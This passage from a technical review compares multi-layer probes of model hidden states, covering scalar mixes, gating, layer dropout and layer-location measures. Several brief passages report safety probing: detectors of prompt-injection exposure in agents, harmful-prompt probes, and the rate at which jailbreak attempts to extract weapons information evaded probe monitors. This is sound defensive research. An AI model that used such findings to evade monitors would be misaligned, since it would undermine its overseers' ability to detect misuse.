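where the head weights $r_{\ell,j}$ within each layer also sum to 1. They used these weights to find attention heads that were useful for explaining the system's scores.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect whether a language model had taken an answer from its prompt or from memory. Their linear probe used a softmax mix, but they switched to sparsemax for their MLP probe because MLP probes with softmax tended to spread their weight over many layers.

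Barreiros, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Open-Vocabulary Keyword Spotting*, pushed harder for sparsity. They wanted to find spoken keywords using only a few of the 32 layers in the encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Besides using sparsemax, they added the entropy of the weights to the loss,

$$-\sum_\ell p_\ell \log p_\ell,$$

which is largest for equal weights and zero when one layer has all the weight. The term therefore works in the opposite direction to the ELMo penalty. Training kept layers 14, 16 and 32. Their method scales the layers by these weights but doesn't add them together, so the classifier still receives each one separately.

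On recordings of research talks, the three layers alone reached an F1 of 37, compared with 65 for an earlier system that used twelve layers of a smaller Whisper model. F1 rose to 69 after Barreiros and colleagues added trained modules to compress the hidden states. The selected layers evidently held enough information, but the classifier needed more trained steps to use it.

Once sparsemax sets a layer's weight to zero during training, a small change in that layer's $a_\ell$ has no effect on the output, so the prediction error gives $a_\ell$ no gradient. The layer regains a nonzero weight only if the other layers' values change enough to lower the threshold. Under a group lasso, by contrast, the prediction error can bring a layer back directly.

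### Separate mixes for two spans

A task with two spans may need different information from each of them. To label the grammatical relation between "I" and "saw", for instance, a probe might need one kind of information about the pronoun and another about the verb. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, therefore trained two mixes, one for each word:

$$h_{\mathrm{src}} = \gamma_{\mathrm{src}} \sum_\ell s_\ell^{\mathrm{src}}\, h_{\mathrm{src},\ell}, \qquad h_{\mathrm{tgt}} = \gamma_{\mathrm{tgt}} \sum_\ell s_\ell^{\mathrm{tgt}}\, h_{\mathrm{tgt},\ell}.$$

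Here "src" and "tgt" stand for source and target, "saw" and "I" in the example. On a multilingual BERT model with 13 hidden states per token, the second mix adds only 14 parameters. They found that the two sets of weights could differ substantially, in ways that made linguistic sense. A shared mix would have forced both words to use the same compromise set of weights. They also replaced the usual MLP with a linear map to the labels, so each of their mixes is a constrained concatenation in the exact sense proved above.

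### Weights that depend on the input

In all the mixes so far, the weights are fixed after training. A gated mix computes new weights for each input $x$:

$$h_{\mathrm{mix}}(x) = \sum_{\ell} s_\ell(x)\, h_\ell(x).$$

When the weights depend on the input, the probe is still a scalar mix for any one input, with matrix $s_\ell(x)W$ for layer $\ell$. Across inputs, the probe is no longer linear in the concatenated hidden states, because the hidden states can also affect the weights.

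Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, use one of the simplest gates in probes for harmful prompts and sentiment. They first condense all the tokens in each layer into one vector $v_\ell$, and then compute

$$s(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\tanh(q^\top v_0), \dots, \tanh(q^\top v_L)\big),$$

where $q$ is a single learned vector shared by all layers. The tanh function keeps each value between −1 and 1, which limits how selective the gate can be. No layer can have more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. On Llama-3.2-3B, which has 29 hidden states, a single layer can receive at most 21% of the weight. This gate can therefore favour some layers, but it can't pick out one and ignore the rest.

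Other gates compute their weights from different inputs. *Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation* (2026), which works with infrared spectra of molecules, describes a gate that averages a token's hidden states over all layers, then applies a linear map and a softmax to produce one weight per layer. A feature that flips sign between layers can cancel out in this average, leaving the gate unable to respond to it. In *BEAT2AASIST model with layer fusion for ESDD 2026 Challenge* (2025), one gate uses a small convolutional network to compute the weights from a spectrogram of the sound instead of the hidden states.

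ElNokrashy and colleagues use attention over layers. The model's last hidden state $h_L$ passes through a small network to give a query $q(h_L)$, and each layer has a learned key $k_\ell$ that is the same for every input. The output is

$$h_L + \sum_{\ell} s_\ell\, f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}\big(q(h_L)^\top k_1, \dots, q(h_L)^\top k_L\big).$$

Because each $f_\ell$ is a separate small network, with normalisation at the end, this method can read different directions in different layers, but it needs far more parameters than a scalar mix. On a 24-block model it adds 26.4 million parameters, slightly more than the 25.2 million for their version of concatenation, which maps all the layers to a single vector of the model's width.

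### Layer dropout

A learned mix can come to depend heavily on one layer. Kondratyuk and Straka (2019), in *75 Languages, 1 Model*, tried to prevent this in UDify, a system that predicts parts of speech, other word features, dictionary forms and dependency trees. UDify uses the ELMo formula on the 12 blocks of multilingual BERT, with a separate mix for each of the four tasks. At every training step, layer dropout sets each $a_\ell$ to $-\infty$ with probability 0.1. The weights for that step are

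$$s_\ell = \frac{m_\ell\, e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{a_k}},$$

where $m_\ell$ is 0 for a dropped layer and 1 otherwise. The remaining weights grow in proportion to make up the total. If a layer with a weight of 0.8 drops out and the others stay, each of the others becomes five times as large. With 12 layers, about 72% of training steps lose at least one.

Their stated reason for dropping layers during training was to keep the classifiers from "overfitting to the information in any single layer". They also say that redistributing the weight forces the network to use the information in all of BERT's layers. The first claim is plausible, since a classifier that relies on one layer will do badly in the tenth of training steps that drop it. The second is too strong. A mix that puts its weight on three layers loses all three in only one step in a thousand, and a neighbouring layer can often replace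 one that is dropped.

The trained mixes for all four tasks gave high weight to the last three layers. The mixes for word features and dictionary forms also used the first three, while the middle layers got little weight. The mixes therefore concentrated on a few layers despite layer dropout, although they might have concentrated even more without it.

Kondratyuk and Straka used layer dropout alongside several other measures, including masking 20% of the input tokens and applying a dropout rate of 0.5 to the hidden states before mixing. With all of these measures, they could train for 80 passes through the data before overfitting began, compared with about 10 otherwise. They did not test whether layer dropout itself reduces overfitting, because they never removed it alone.

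One experiment compared three ways of combining layers by the share of words for which the system found both the correct grammatical head and the correct relation to it, averaged over all treebanks with training data. A separate mix for each task scored 80.43%, one mix shared by all tasks scored 79.49%, and a plain sum of the layers scored 79.33%. Most of the gain over the plain sum came from giving each task its own weights.

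UDify also differs from a probe in that it froze BERT only for the first pass through the data. After that, training could move information into the layers that the mixes favoured, or spread it across layers to make up for layer dropout. In a frozen model, layer dropout can change only the mixing weights and the classifier.

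## Whether combined layers predict better than one layer

Multi-layer probes usually predict better than a probe on the last layer. It is much less clear whether they beat a probe on the best single layer, because few studies make that comparison. The last layer is a weak baseline. When Batra and colleagues compared the layers of encoders, the best layer, chosen after seeing the results, beat the last one by 3.0 percentage points. A multi-layer probe with a similar gain may therefore be benefiting from access to a better layer, not from combining layers.

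### What a fair comparison needs

The single-layer probe should use the best layer, chosen on validation data. A layer fixed in advance may be a poor one, which would exaggerate the benefit of combining layers, while choosing the layer by its test score inflates the single-layer result. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this inflation for probes on 12 layers per model. It split the words in its data into three groups and, for each group, used the layer with the best accuracy on the other two. Choosing the layer with the best test accuracy instead raised the average score by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. Several of the gains reported for multi-layer probes are no larger than that.

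Both probes also need equal tuning, which is different from equal settings. Suppose a concatenated vector consists of $K$ identical copies of one layer, and a single-layer probe with weight vector $w$ predicts well. The concatenated probe can make the same predictions with weights $w/K$ on every copy. Its ridge penalty is then

$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert \frac{w}{K} \right\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\lambda}{K}\,\lVert w \rVert_2^2,$$

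so the same $\lambda$ is $K$ times weaker for the concatenated probe. Real layers are not identical, but neighbouring ones are similar enough that a value of $\lambda$ that suits one probe can handicap the other. Each probe needs its own search.

Random variation between training runs can also affect the comparison. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with different random starting weights varied widely in quality, especially non-linear ones, and that picking the best of many on validation data improved the test results. A researcher who picks the best of ten multi-layer probes but trains only one single-layer probe therefore gives the multi-layer probe an advantage unrelated to its layers. Starting weights hardly matter for a linear probe trained to convergence with a ridge penalty, since only one set of weights minimises its loss. For such probes, repeating the comparison on different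 splits of the data is more informative.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, probes on three concatenated adjacent layers had a lower mean AUROC over four positions in the model than single-layer probes. The best score barely changed, from 0.972 to 0.971, but the lowest fell further, from 0.948 to 0.921. All the probes used the same learning rate, batch size and 10 passes through the data, so the wider probes may have done worse because those settings did not suit them.

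### Early comparisons

Peters and colleagues tested ELMo's layers in three systems on development data. In the table, the plain average is the mix with a strong penalty on its layer weights, and the learned mix is the one with a weak penalty.

| Task | Top layer only | Plain average | Learned mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question answering (F1) | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Sentence inference (accuracy) | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
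| Semantic role labelling (F1) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

The learned mix beat the top layer by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The plain average accounted for at least half of each gain, and learning the weights added the remaining 0.2 points. The comparison leaves out ELMo's first contextual layer, which can be more accurate than the top layer, as it was in Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), who introduced BERT, tried more combinations. They froze the 12-block version and trained a small recurrent network on its hidden states to find names of people, places and organisations. The scores are averages over five training runs, again on development data.

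| Input from BERT | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Layer 0 | 91.0 |
| Layer 11 | 95.6 |
| Layer 12 (last) | 94.9 |
| Weighted sum of the last four layers | 95.9 |
| Concatenation of the last four layers | 96.1 |
| Weighted sum of all 12 blocks' layers | 95.5 |

Switching from the last layer to layer 11 raised the score by 0.7 points, more than the further 0.5 gained by concatenating four layers. The weighted sum of all 12 layers scored slightly lower than layer 11 alone. The comparison includes only three of the 13 single layers, so another one might have matched the concatenation.

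In the first edge-probing paper, Tenney and colleagues compared a scalar mix of all layers with a concatenation of layer 0 and the top layer. The mix raised average F1 from 83.2 to 84.4 on GPT, an early OpenAI model, from 84.8 to 86.3 on the 12-block BERT, and from 84.2 to 87.3 on BERT-large. BERT-large therefore scored below the smaller BERT with the concatenation but a point above it with the mix.

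The mixing and concatenation probes had access to different layers, so these results don't show that mixing itself works better. Tenney and colleagues attributed the gain to the middle layers, which only the mixing probe could use. The differences between tasks fit that explanation. On BERT-large, the score for labelling phrase types rose from 80.1 to 87.0, while the score for part-of-speech tagging, where the word alone is usually enough to determine the tag, rose only from 96.5 to 96.9. A probe on one good middle layer might have gained as much. About a quarter of the average gain on BERT-large came from a single small coreference test, where the 95% confidence interval was about ±6 points.

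### All layers against one fixed layer

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* offers a more direct comparison. It labels a task as needing a tool if the model fails the task without one. Linear probes, trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others, predict this label from the hidden states of the prompt's last token. The table gives their AUROC on six models.

| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer | Gain over the better single layer |
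|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.024 |

A gain of this size on all six models is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper concludes that the information is distributed across the network, but it compares the combined layers with only two fixed layers out of the 29 to 81 in each model. The middle layer did better than the last layer on four models and worse on two, so neither is a reliable substitute for the best single layer.

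Part of the gap may also come from a penalty that was too strong for the single-layer probes. The study used $\lambda = 10{,}000$ throughout, which is close to the best value for the all-layer probe. If Llama-3.3-70B's 81 layers were identical, that setting would constrain a single-layer probe as strongly as $\lambda = 810{,}000$ constrains the all-layer one. At 100,000, the largest value the study tried on the all-layer probe, AUROC had already fallen on every model, by up to 0.022. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each layer would test this explanation, and it would be quick because these probes train in seconds.

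*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* compared probes for harmful content trained on a single layer with probes trained on all layers concatenated, using three random seeds. The single layer was fixed in advance at 80% of the model's depth. Linear probes did about equally well with either input. MLP probes with 64 hidden units did worse with all layers than with the single layer on both datasets. Because the single layer wasn't chosen for its score, one chosen on validation data might have done better.

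In Anthropic's tests, probes worked better when they used every layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tests linear probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get a model to reveal dangerous information about weapons. Each probe's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that concatenated all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The rate was consistently higher for probes that used fewer layers. More training data did not improve the all-layer probe, so it probably had enough examples. This may explain why the extra inputs helped here, whereas the tool-use probes, with only 900 examples, needed a strong penalty.

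### Attention over layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro compared three ways of combining hidden states, first across tokens and then across layers: simple pooling, the gate described earlier, and multi-head attention, which has about 35 million parameters. On prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real messages to chatbots, the three methods reached F1 scores of 73.5, 80.5 and 84.5 with Llama-3.2-3B. They ranked in the same order on two larger models.

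All three methods use every layer, so their ranking shows that it matters how the layers are combined, but not that combining them works better than using one. Each method also changes how the probe condenses tokens, which may account for some or all of the improvement. The closest to a single-layer comparison is SentriLlama, an earlier method that cuts off the same Llama model at a selected layer and trains a classifier on it.

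| Dataset | One selected layer (SentriLlama) | All layers, gate | All layers, attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDB film reviews | 95.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| SST-2 short reviews | 95.9 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Emotion | 82.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |

One layer was enough to tell positive from negative reviews, but attention over all layers was 5.5 percentage points more accurate at telling several emotions apart. The tuning was not matched, because Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations of their own probes per dataset but took SentriLlama's scores from the paper that introduced it.

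In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison on nine vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their probe takes the model's summary token and the average of the patch tokens from every layer, and uses attention to weight these vectors. They measured gains over a linear probe on the last layer's summary token. The table averages their published gains across 20 image datasets.

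| Probe | Layers | Vectors from each layer | Mean gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Linear | Last | Summary token and patch average | 1.3 |
| Attention | Last | Summary token and patch average | 1.8 |
| Attention | Last | Every token | 5.3 |
| Linear, concatenated | All | Summary token and patch average | 3.8 |
| Attention | All | Summary token and patch average | 5.5 |

With the same kind of probe and two vectors per layer, using all layers instead of only the last raised the gain from 1.8 to 5.5 points. The other layers therefore hold useful information that the last layer's two vectors lack. But a probe that used every token in the last layer did nearly as well, with a mean gain of 5.3 points, so much of that information is also in the last layer, spread over its patches.

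The two strongest probes were attention over all layers and attention over every token of the last layer. The last-layer probe did best on six of the 20 datasets, including street-view house numbers, car models and aircraft types, where the answer depends on small details. But it was less accurate than the plain linear probe on three datasets, while the all-layer probe was more accurate than the linear probe on all 20. The all-layer probe is therefore safer for someone who has to choose a method before seeing the task.

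Concatenation was more erratic. It gained 24.4 points on the house numbers but lost accuracy on four datasets. The largest drop was 2.0 points, on breeds of cats and dogs. Ciernik and colleagues call it unstable. The linear classifier may have needed a stronger penalty on those datasets. The researchers ran each experiment once, after preliminary tests showed little variation between seeds.

None of these probes uses the best single layer alone. According to the conference slides for the same work, *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, early layers differ a lot from the last one but reach comparable or higher accuracy. This is presented there as evidence that the layers complement each other. It is also a reason to doubt the baseline, since a single layer that beats the last one would account for part of the 3.7-point gain from adding layers.

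### The gain from one well-chosen location

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes to measure how much a probe can gain from a better location, without combining representations. They probed both inside and between the blocks, at eight points per block, including the outputs of the attention module, the MLP and the normalisation steps.

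In nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the best location for a probe was the normalised vector that enters the MLP about 60% of the way through the model ($h'_\ell$ after layer normalisation, in the earlier notation). A probe there scored 2.44 percentage points higher than a probe on the last hidden state, averaged over 24 classification tasks, and it did better on all nine models. Using the test scores to choose the best location for each model would have added only about 0.4 points more.

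Changing the depth alone helped much less. The ordinary hidden state at 60% depth scored 0.5 points higher on average but 1.1 points lower on the smallest Llama model. Some of the normalised vector's benefit may come from its scale. Multi-layer probes often normalise each layer before combining them, so if they are compared with a single-layer probe that gets raw hidden states, a gain from normalisation can look like a gain from combining layers.

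Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% depth and the normalised vector after seeing the results, so the 2.44-point gain is biased upward, though probably only slightly, since they made one choice for all models and tasks. They did not test combined layers, and their tasks differ from those in the studies of multi-layer probes, so their figure can't be subtracted from the gains in those studies. It does show that a multi-layer probe can beat the last hidden state by two points and still be no better than a probe on one vector from an earlier layer. Similarly, in research on speech models, one layer often matches a learned weighted sum of layers.

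For image models, the best fixed choice was instead the activations inside the last block's MLP, which form a longer vector than the hidden state. Among models with 307 million parameters, the average gain ranged from 0.4 points on DINOv3, a recent model from Meta, to 2.3 on an older supervised vision transformer. Across all sizes, these activations beat the last hidden state in 63.7% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, so they are less dependable than the best fixed choice for language models.

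### Shifted data

Adding layers is especially risky when the test data differ from the training data. Several layers may predict a label equally well on the training data, but only some of them still predict it well on data from a different source. A validation set from the same source as the training data can't be used to identify those layers.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that linear probes trained to separate true from false statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onward on statements without negation. On negated statements, the probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes on the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

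Suppose a multi-layer probe gave equal weight to layers 4 to 30, and each layer contributed a score of $y$ on ordinary statements, where $y$ is +1 or −1. If seven of the 27 layers reversed their sign on negated statements, the average score would be

$$\frac{20y - 7y}{27} \approx 0.48\,y.$$

The combined probe would still favor the correct answer, but with half the margin, so noise would cause more errors. A probe on one middle layer would keep its full margin. A probe on layer 4 would get nearly everything wrong, and validation on ordinary statements would not reveal the problem. In this example, combining layers is somewhat less accurate than using the best single layer, but it avoids the risk of choosing the worst one.

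Leaving out the early layers doesn't always help. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used linear probes to estimate how well language learners write. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probes on the later layers, after about layer 25, failed on essays from other collections. For image models, the best depth can depend on how much the test images differ from the training images. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted versions. As the corruption grew more severe, the best location moved to earlier layers, and the gain from choosing it grew. A layer chosen on clean validation images would therefore tend to be too deep for badly corrupted ones. A concatenated probe can't adjust to the corruption either, because its weights are fixed after training.

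Few studies have directly tested multi-layer probes on data that differ from their training data, and the results are mixed. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained probes on WildGuardMix, a large collection of safe and harmful prompts, and tested them on ToxicChat. The table compares these probes' F1 scores with those of probes trained on ToxicChat.

| Way of combining layers | Trained on ToxicChat | Trained on WildGuardMix | Drop |
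|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooling | 73.5 | 53.3 | 20.2 |
| Gate | 80.5 | 64.8 | 15.7 |
| Attention | 84.5 | 72.9 | 11.6 |

The attention probe, which has by far the most parameters, lost the least, so extra capacity did not make the probes more fragile here. ShieldHead, a classifier on the last layer alone, scored 64.3 and 67.7 on the same test with two larger models, which is level with or slightly ahead of the gate and behind the attention probe. Meyoyan and Del Corro treat such comparisons as indicative only, because the models and training data differ.

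The attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also differ somewhat from the training data, because they came from people whose exchanges the researchers had kept out of training. Using all layers still gave the best result. The tool-use study trained its all-layer probe on three of the five task types in each category and tested it on all five. This probe was about as useful for deciding when to call a tool as one trained on every type, but the study did not run this test on a single-layer probe.

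## Cumulative scoring, the center of gravity and the expected layer

Researchers also use multi-layer probes to estimate how deep in a model a property sits. In their study of BERT, Tenney and colleagues defined two averages over layer numbers for this purpose. The center of gravity weights each layer by its mixing weight. The expected layer weights each layer by how much a probe's score improves when the probe gains access to that layer. Later studies applied one or both to other languages, labels and models. The two averages can differ greatly even for the same model and task.

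### The formulas

The center of gravity comes from a single probe on a scalar mix of all the layers. If $s_\ell$ is the mixing weight of layer $\ell$ after training, then

$$\text{center of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell.$$

The weights sum to 1, so the center of gravity lies between 0 and $L$. Tenney and colleagues assume that a layer with a larger weight holds more information about the task. Equal weights on BERT-large's 25 hidden states give a center of gravity of 12, so a value near 12 can come from weights that cluster in the middle of the model or from weights that are spread evenly across it.

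The expected layer requires a series of probes. Probe $P_\ell$ reads a scalar mix of layers 0 to $\ell$ only,

$$h_{\mathrm{mix}}^{(\ell)} = \gamma^{(\ell)} \sum_{k=0}^{\ell} s_k^{(\ell)} h_k,$$

and has its own classifier and its own mixing weights. $P_0$ sees nothing but the token embeddings, and $P_L$ is the same probe that supplies the center of gravity. Each probe has only one more parameter than the one before it, so extra capacity explains little of any rise in the score. If $S(\ell)$ is the score of $P_\ell$ on evaluation data, the differential score of layer $\ell$ is

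$$\Delta(\ell) = S(\ell) - S(\ell-1),$$

and the expected layer is

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta(\ell)}.$$

Both sums start at layer 1, so the average excludes whatever $P_0$ gets right from the embeddings alone. It also excludes the errors that remain when the probe has every layer. Tenney and colleagues describe the result as roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, among examples that need context and that the model eventually resolves. They call it a pseudo-expectation because F1 is not an average over examples. One more correct answer always raises accuracy by the same amount, but its effect on F1 depends on the probe's other predictions.

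The denominator equals $S(L) - S(0)$, the total gain from context, and the whole formula can be rearranged as

$$\text{expected layer} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{S(L) - S(\ell)}{S(L) - S(0)}.$$

Each term is the share of the total gain still missing after layer $\ell$. A large early jump in the score makes all the later terms small, so the expected layer is low even if the score keeps rising slowly up to the last layer.

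Tenney and colleagues wanted both measures because the two measures draw on different data. The mixing weights are learned entirely from the training set and show how the probe combines the layers. They can't show at what depth an example becomes predictable, because they are parameters of one classifier and don't describe a distribution over examples. The differential scores are computed on an evaluation set, so a layer's score is positive only if adding that layer improves predictions on new text.

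### A four-layer example

Suppose a model has four blocks, and a researcher trains the five cumulative probes and reads the mixing weights from the last of them.

| Layer | Cumulative F1 | Differential score | Mixing weight in the full probe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60 | – | 0.05 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 84 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 86 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 90 | 4 | 0.25 |

The expected layer is

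$$\frac{1\cdot 20 + 2\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 2 + 4\cdot 4}{20+4+2+4} = \frac{50}{30} \approx 1.67,$$

and the center of gravity is

$$0\cdot 0.05 + 1\cdot 0.10 + 2\cdot 0.20 + 3\cdot 0.40 + 4\cdot 0.25 = 2.70.$$

The treatment of layer 0 does not explain the gap between the center of gravity and the expected layer. Dropping layer 0 from the mixing weights and rescaling the rest would raise the center of gravity to 2.84. Including the 60 points from layer 0 when calculating the expected layer would lower it to 0.56.

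Both figures can be right because of how the residual stream works. Suppose block 1 adds a feature that lets the probe classify most of the easy cases. Cumulative scoring credits those cases to layer 1 because the feature first becomes available there. But the feature is still in the residual stream at layers 2, 3 and 4, so the full probe can read it from those layers, along with whatever the later blocks have added for the harder cases. Putting weight on layer 1 therefore gains the probe little. If the last block also removes something useful, a blend of layers 3 and 4 will work better than layer 4 alone.

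Training has a similar effect. An example that the probe already labels correctly with high confidence contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so late in training the hard examples have most of the influence on the mixing weights. In the differential scores, easy examples count as much as hard ones, and there are usually more of them.

Neither average shows how spread out the underlying numbers are. Tenney and colleagues therefore also computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each profile from equal shares,

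$$K(p) = \sum_\ell p_\ell \log \frac{p_\ell}{u_\ell},$$

where $p_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s share and $u_\ell$ is the share it would have if all layers were equal. $K$ is zero for equal shares and grows as the profile concentrates on fewer layers. With logarithms to base 2, the mixing weights in the example have a $K$ of 0.28, and the differential scores, once divided by their sum, have a $K$ of 0.57. The second figure is higher mainly because layer 1 accounts for two-thirds of the gain.

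### Eight tasks on BERT

Tenney and colleagues applied the measures to BERT-large on the eight edge-probing tasks described earlier. Each task needs a full series of 25 probes, so the eight tasks require 200.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reports a consistent order in both measures, with part-of-speech information first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The title refers to traditional language-processing software, which ran its steps in much the same order, with each program passing its output to the next. Nobody had built this order into BERT, which learned by predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another.

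For many tasks, the differential scores were highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics many layers before the difficult cases become predictable. They also noticed that when the weights clustered tightly, the largest ones fell on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. That fits the four-layer example, where the full probe gives more weight to layers that already contain most of the useful additions. On this evidence, "coreference comes after parts of speech" is a safer statement than "coreference is at layer 16", because the two measures give a similar order but different layer numbers.

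Syntactic tasks had more concentrated profiles than semantic ones. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and the score kept improving through nearly all the layers. Uniform weights put the center of gravity near layer 12 for any task, so a semantic task with no preferred layers can have a lower center of gravity than a syntactic task whose weights cluster around layer 14. The lower value does not mean that the model handles the semantic task earlier. Kuznetsov and Gurevych point out that proto-roles and relations do not follow the pattern of the other tasks, so the pipeline order covers at most six of the eight tasks.

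Tenney and colleagues left open why the semantic profiles are so flat. BERT may have trouble forming the right abstraction for these tasks, or semantic information may be harder to localise in any model.

Entity labelling shows how a single average can hide two groups of examples. Many entity labels became predictable at layer 1, which lowered the expected layer, but predictions continued to improve through the higher layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that these later improvements may involve fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or to a place with a government.

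### "Toronto" and the order within a sentence

Five of the eight tasks have labels on the same set of sentences, so Tenney and colleagues could follow individual ambiguous sentences through the series of probes. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto" in the playoffs, the probes with access to only the lower layers label "Toronto" as a place. As the probes gain access to more layers, they first identify Toronto as the thing that got smoked, then change its entity label to an organisation, meaning the team. In another sentence, the early probes label "today" as a date, while later ones identify "China Today" as the name of a television network.

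Tenney and colleagues conclude that the pipeline order holds on average, but that BERT often departs from it on individual examples and revises a low-level decision using higher-level information. The sequence of labels is consistent with that account but doesn't establish it. Each label comes from a separately trained probe, and the experiment doesn't test whether the semantic role caused the entity label to change. The sentences were also chosen for their ambiguity, so they can't show how common such revisions are.

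Tenney and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and concentrate on one model. They acknowledge that probes can miss information and can't show how the model uses what they do find, and they recommend combining this kind of analysis with studies of the model's behaviour.

Their appendix repeats the analysis on the 12-block BERT-base. The tasks came in broadly the same order and at similar relative depths as in the 24-block model. The results for ELMo, which has only three layers, were less detailed. Its first contextual layer had the largest mixing weight on every task, so the location of the largest weight did not separate the tasks.

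### Dutch and multilingual BERT

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the pattern holds beyond English. They compared BERTje, a BERT model for Dutch, with multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Both have 12 blocks. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency labelling, named entities and coreference, on six Dutch datasets in all. At every layer they trained a single-layer probe and a cumulative probe.

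Both models roughly followed the pipeline order. The mixing weights usually peaked between layers 5 and 9, then declined toward the top. They changed smoothly from layer to layer, even though the probe is trained without information about which layers are adjacent. For part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling, the weights were also similar on Wikipedia articles and news text, so they did not depend heavily on the choice of training data.

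Multilingual BERT's weights always peaked at an earlier layer than BERTje's, but BERTje's probes put more weight on layer 0 for every task except coreference. De Vries and colleagues attribute this to multilingual BERT sharing its word pieces among many languages, so that a piece on its own carries less information about a Dutch word.

These two differences can shift a center of gravity in opposite directions. Suppose one model's probe has a weight of 0.2 on layer 0 and 0.8 on layer 8, while another's has 0.05 on layer 0 and 0.95 on layer 7. The first peaks at a later layer but has a lower center of gravity, 6.40 compared with 6.65. De Vries and colleagues warn that the center matches the peak only when the weights are roughly bell-shaped, and they compared whole curves instead.

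De Vries and colleagues' cumulative probes improved over the lower layers and stopped improving near the top, where some differential scores were negative. In principle, negative scores shouldn't happen, because $P_\ell$ can give the new layer almost no weight and predict as well as $P_{\ell-1}$. They interpret the negative scores as a sign that the probes sometimes overfit.

Some of the gains were small. Accuracy on named entities ranged only from 97.9% to 99.1%, a difference of about 460 of the 38,488 test examples. For coreference it ranged from 63.0% to 72.9%. An expected layer for named entities would describe only where the model resolves those few hundred examples, not the great majority, which a probe can label at any depth.

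De Vries and colleagues then looked inside a single task. They collected the part-of-speech predictions of all 26 single-layer probes, 13 for each model. On 85% of the test tokens every probe was right, which left 1,720 tokens that at least one probe got wrong. On these, different word classes had different profiles:

- Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, improved over the first six layers and then mostly stayed level.
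- Nouns and proper nouns became recognisable early and stayed fairly stable.
- Verbs went on improving for more layers than nouns did.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

A single number for "part-of-speech tagging" averages over all of these. The predicted tag for an individual word could also change back and forth across layers. BERTje's probes tagged the adjective "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) correctly in the lowest layers, mislabeled it as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and tagged it correctly again after that. Some of this movement may be noise, since each layer's probe is trained separately.

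Together, the results from the two kinds of probe suggest that layers lose some information while gaining other information. Some layers scored worse than the previous layer when probed alone but still raised the cumulative score, so they must have added something useful to the earlier layers. De Vries and colleagues concluded that task information is spread over the network and recommended combining several or all layers when extracting features from a frozen model.

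### The same sentences under different labels

A task's position also depends on how linguists define the labels. Kuznetsov and Gurevych studied semantic roles in sentences annotated under three schemes. PropBank uses numbered roles, such as Arg0 and Arg1, that all verbs share. VerbNet groups verbs into classes and has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument. FrameNet defines roles for specific kinds of situation, such as Buyer and Seller for a commercial transaction. Because the text is the same for all three schemes, any difference between the probes must come from the labels.

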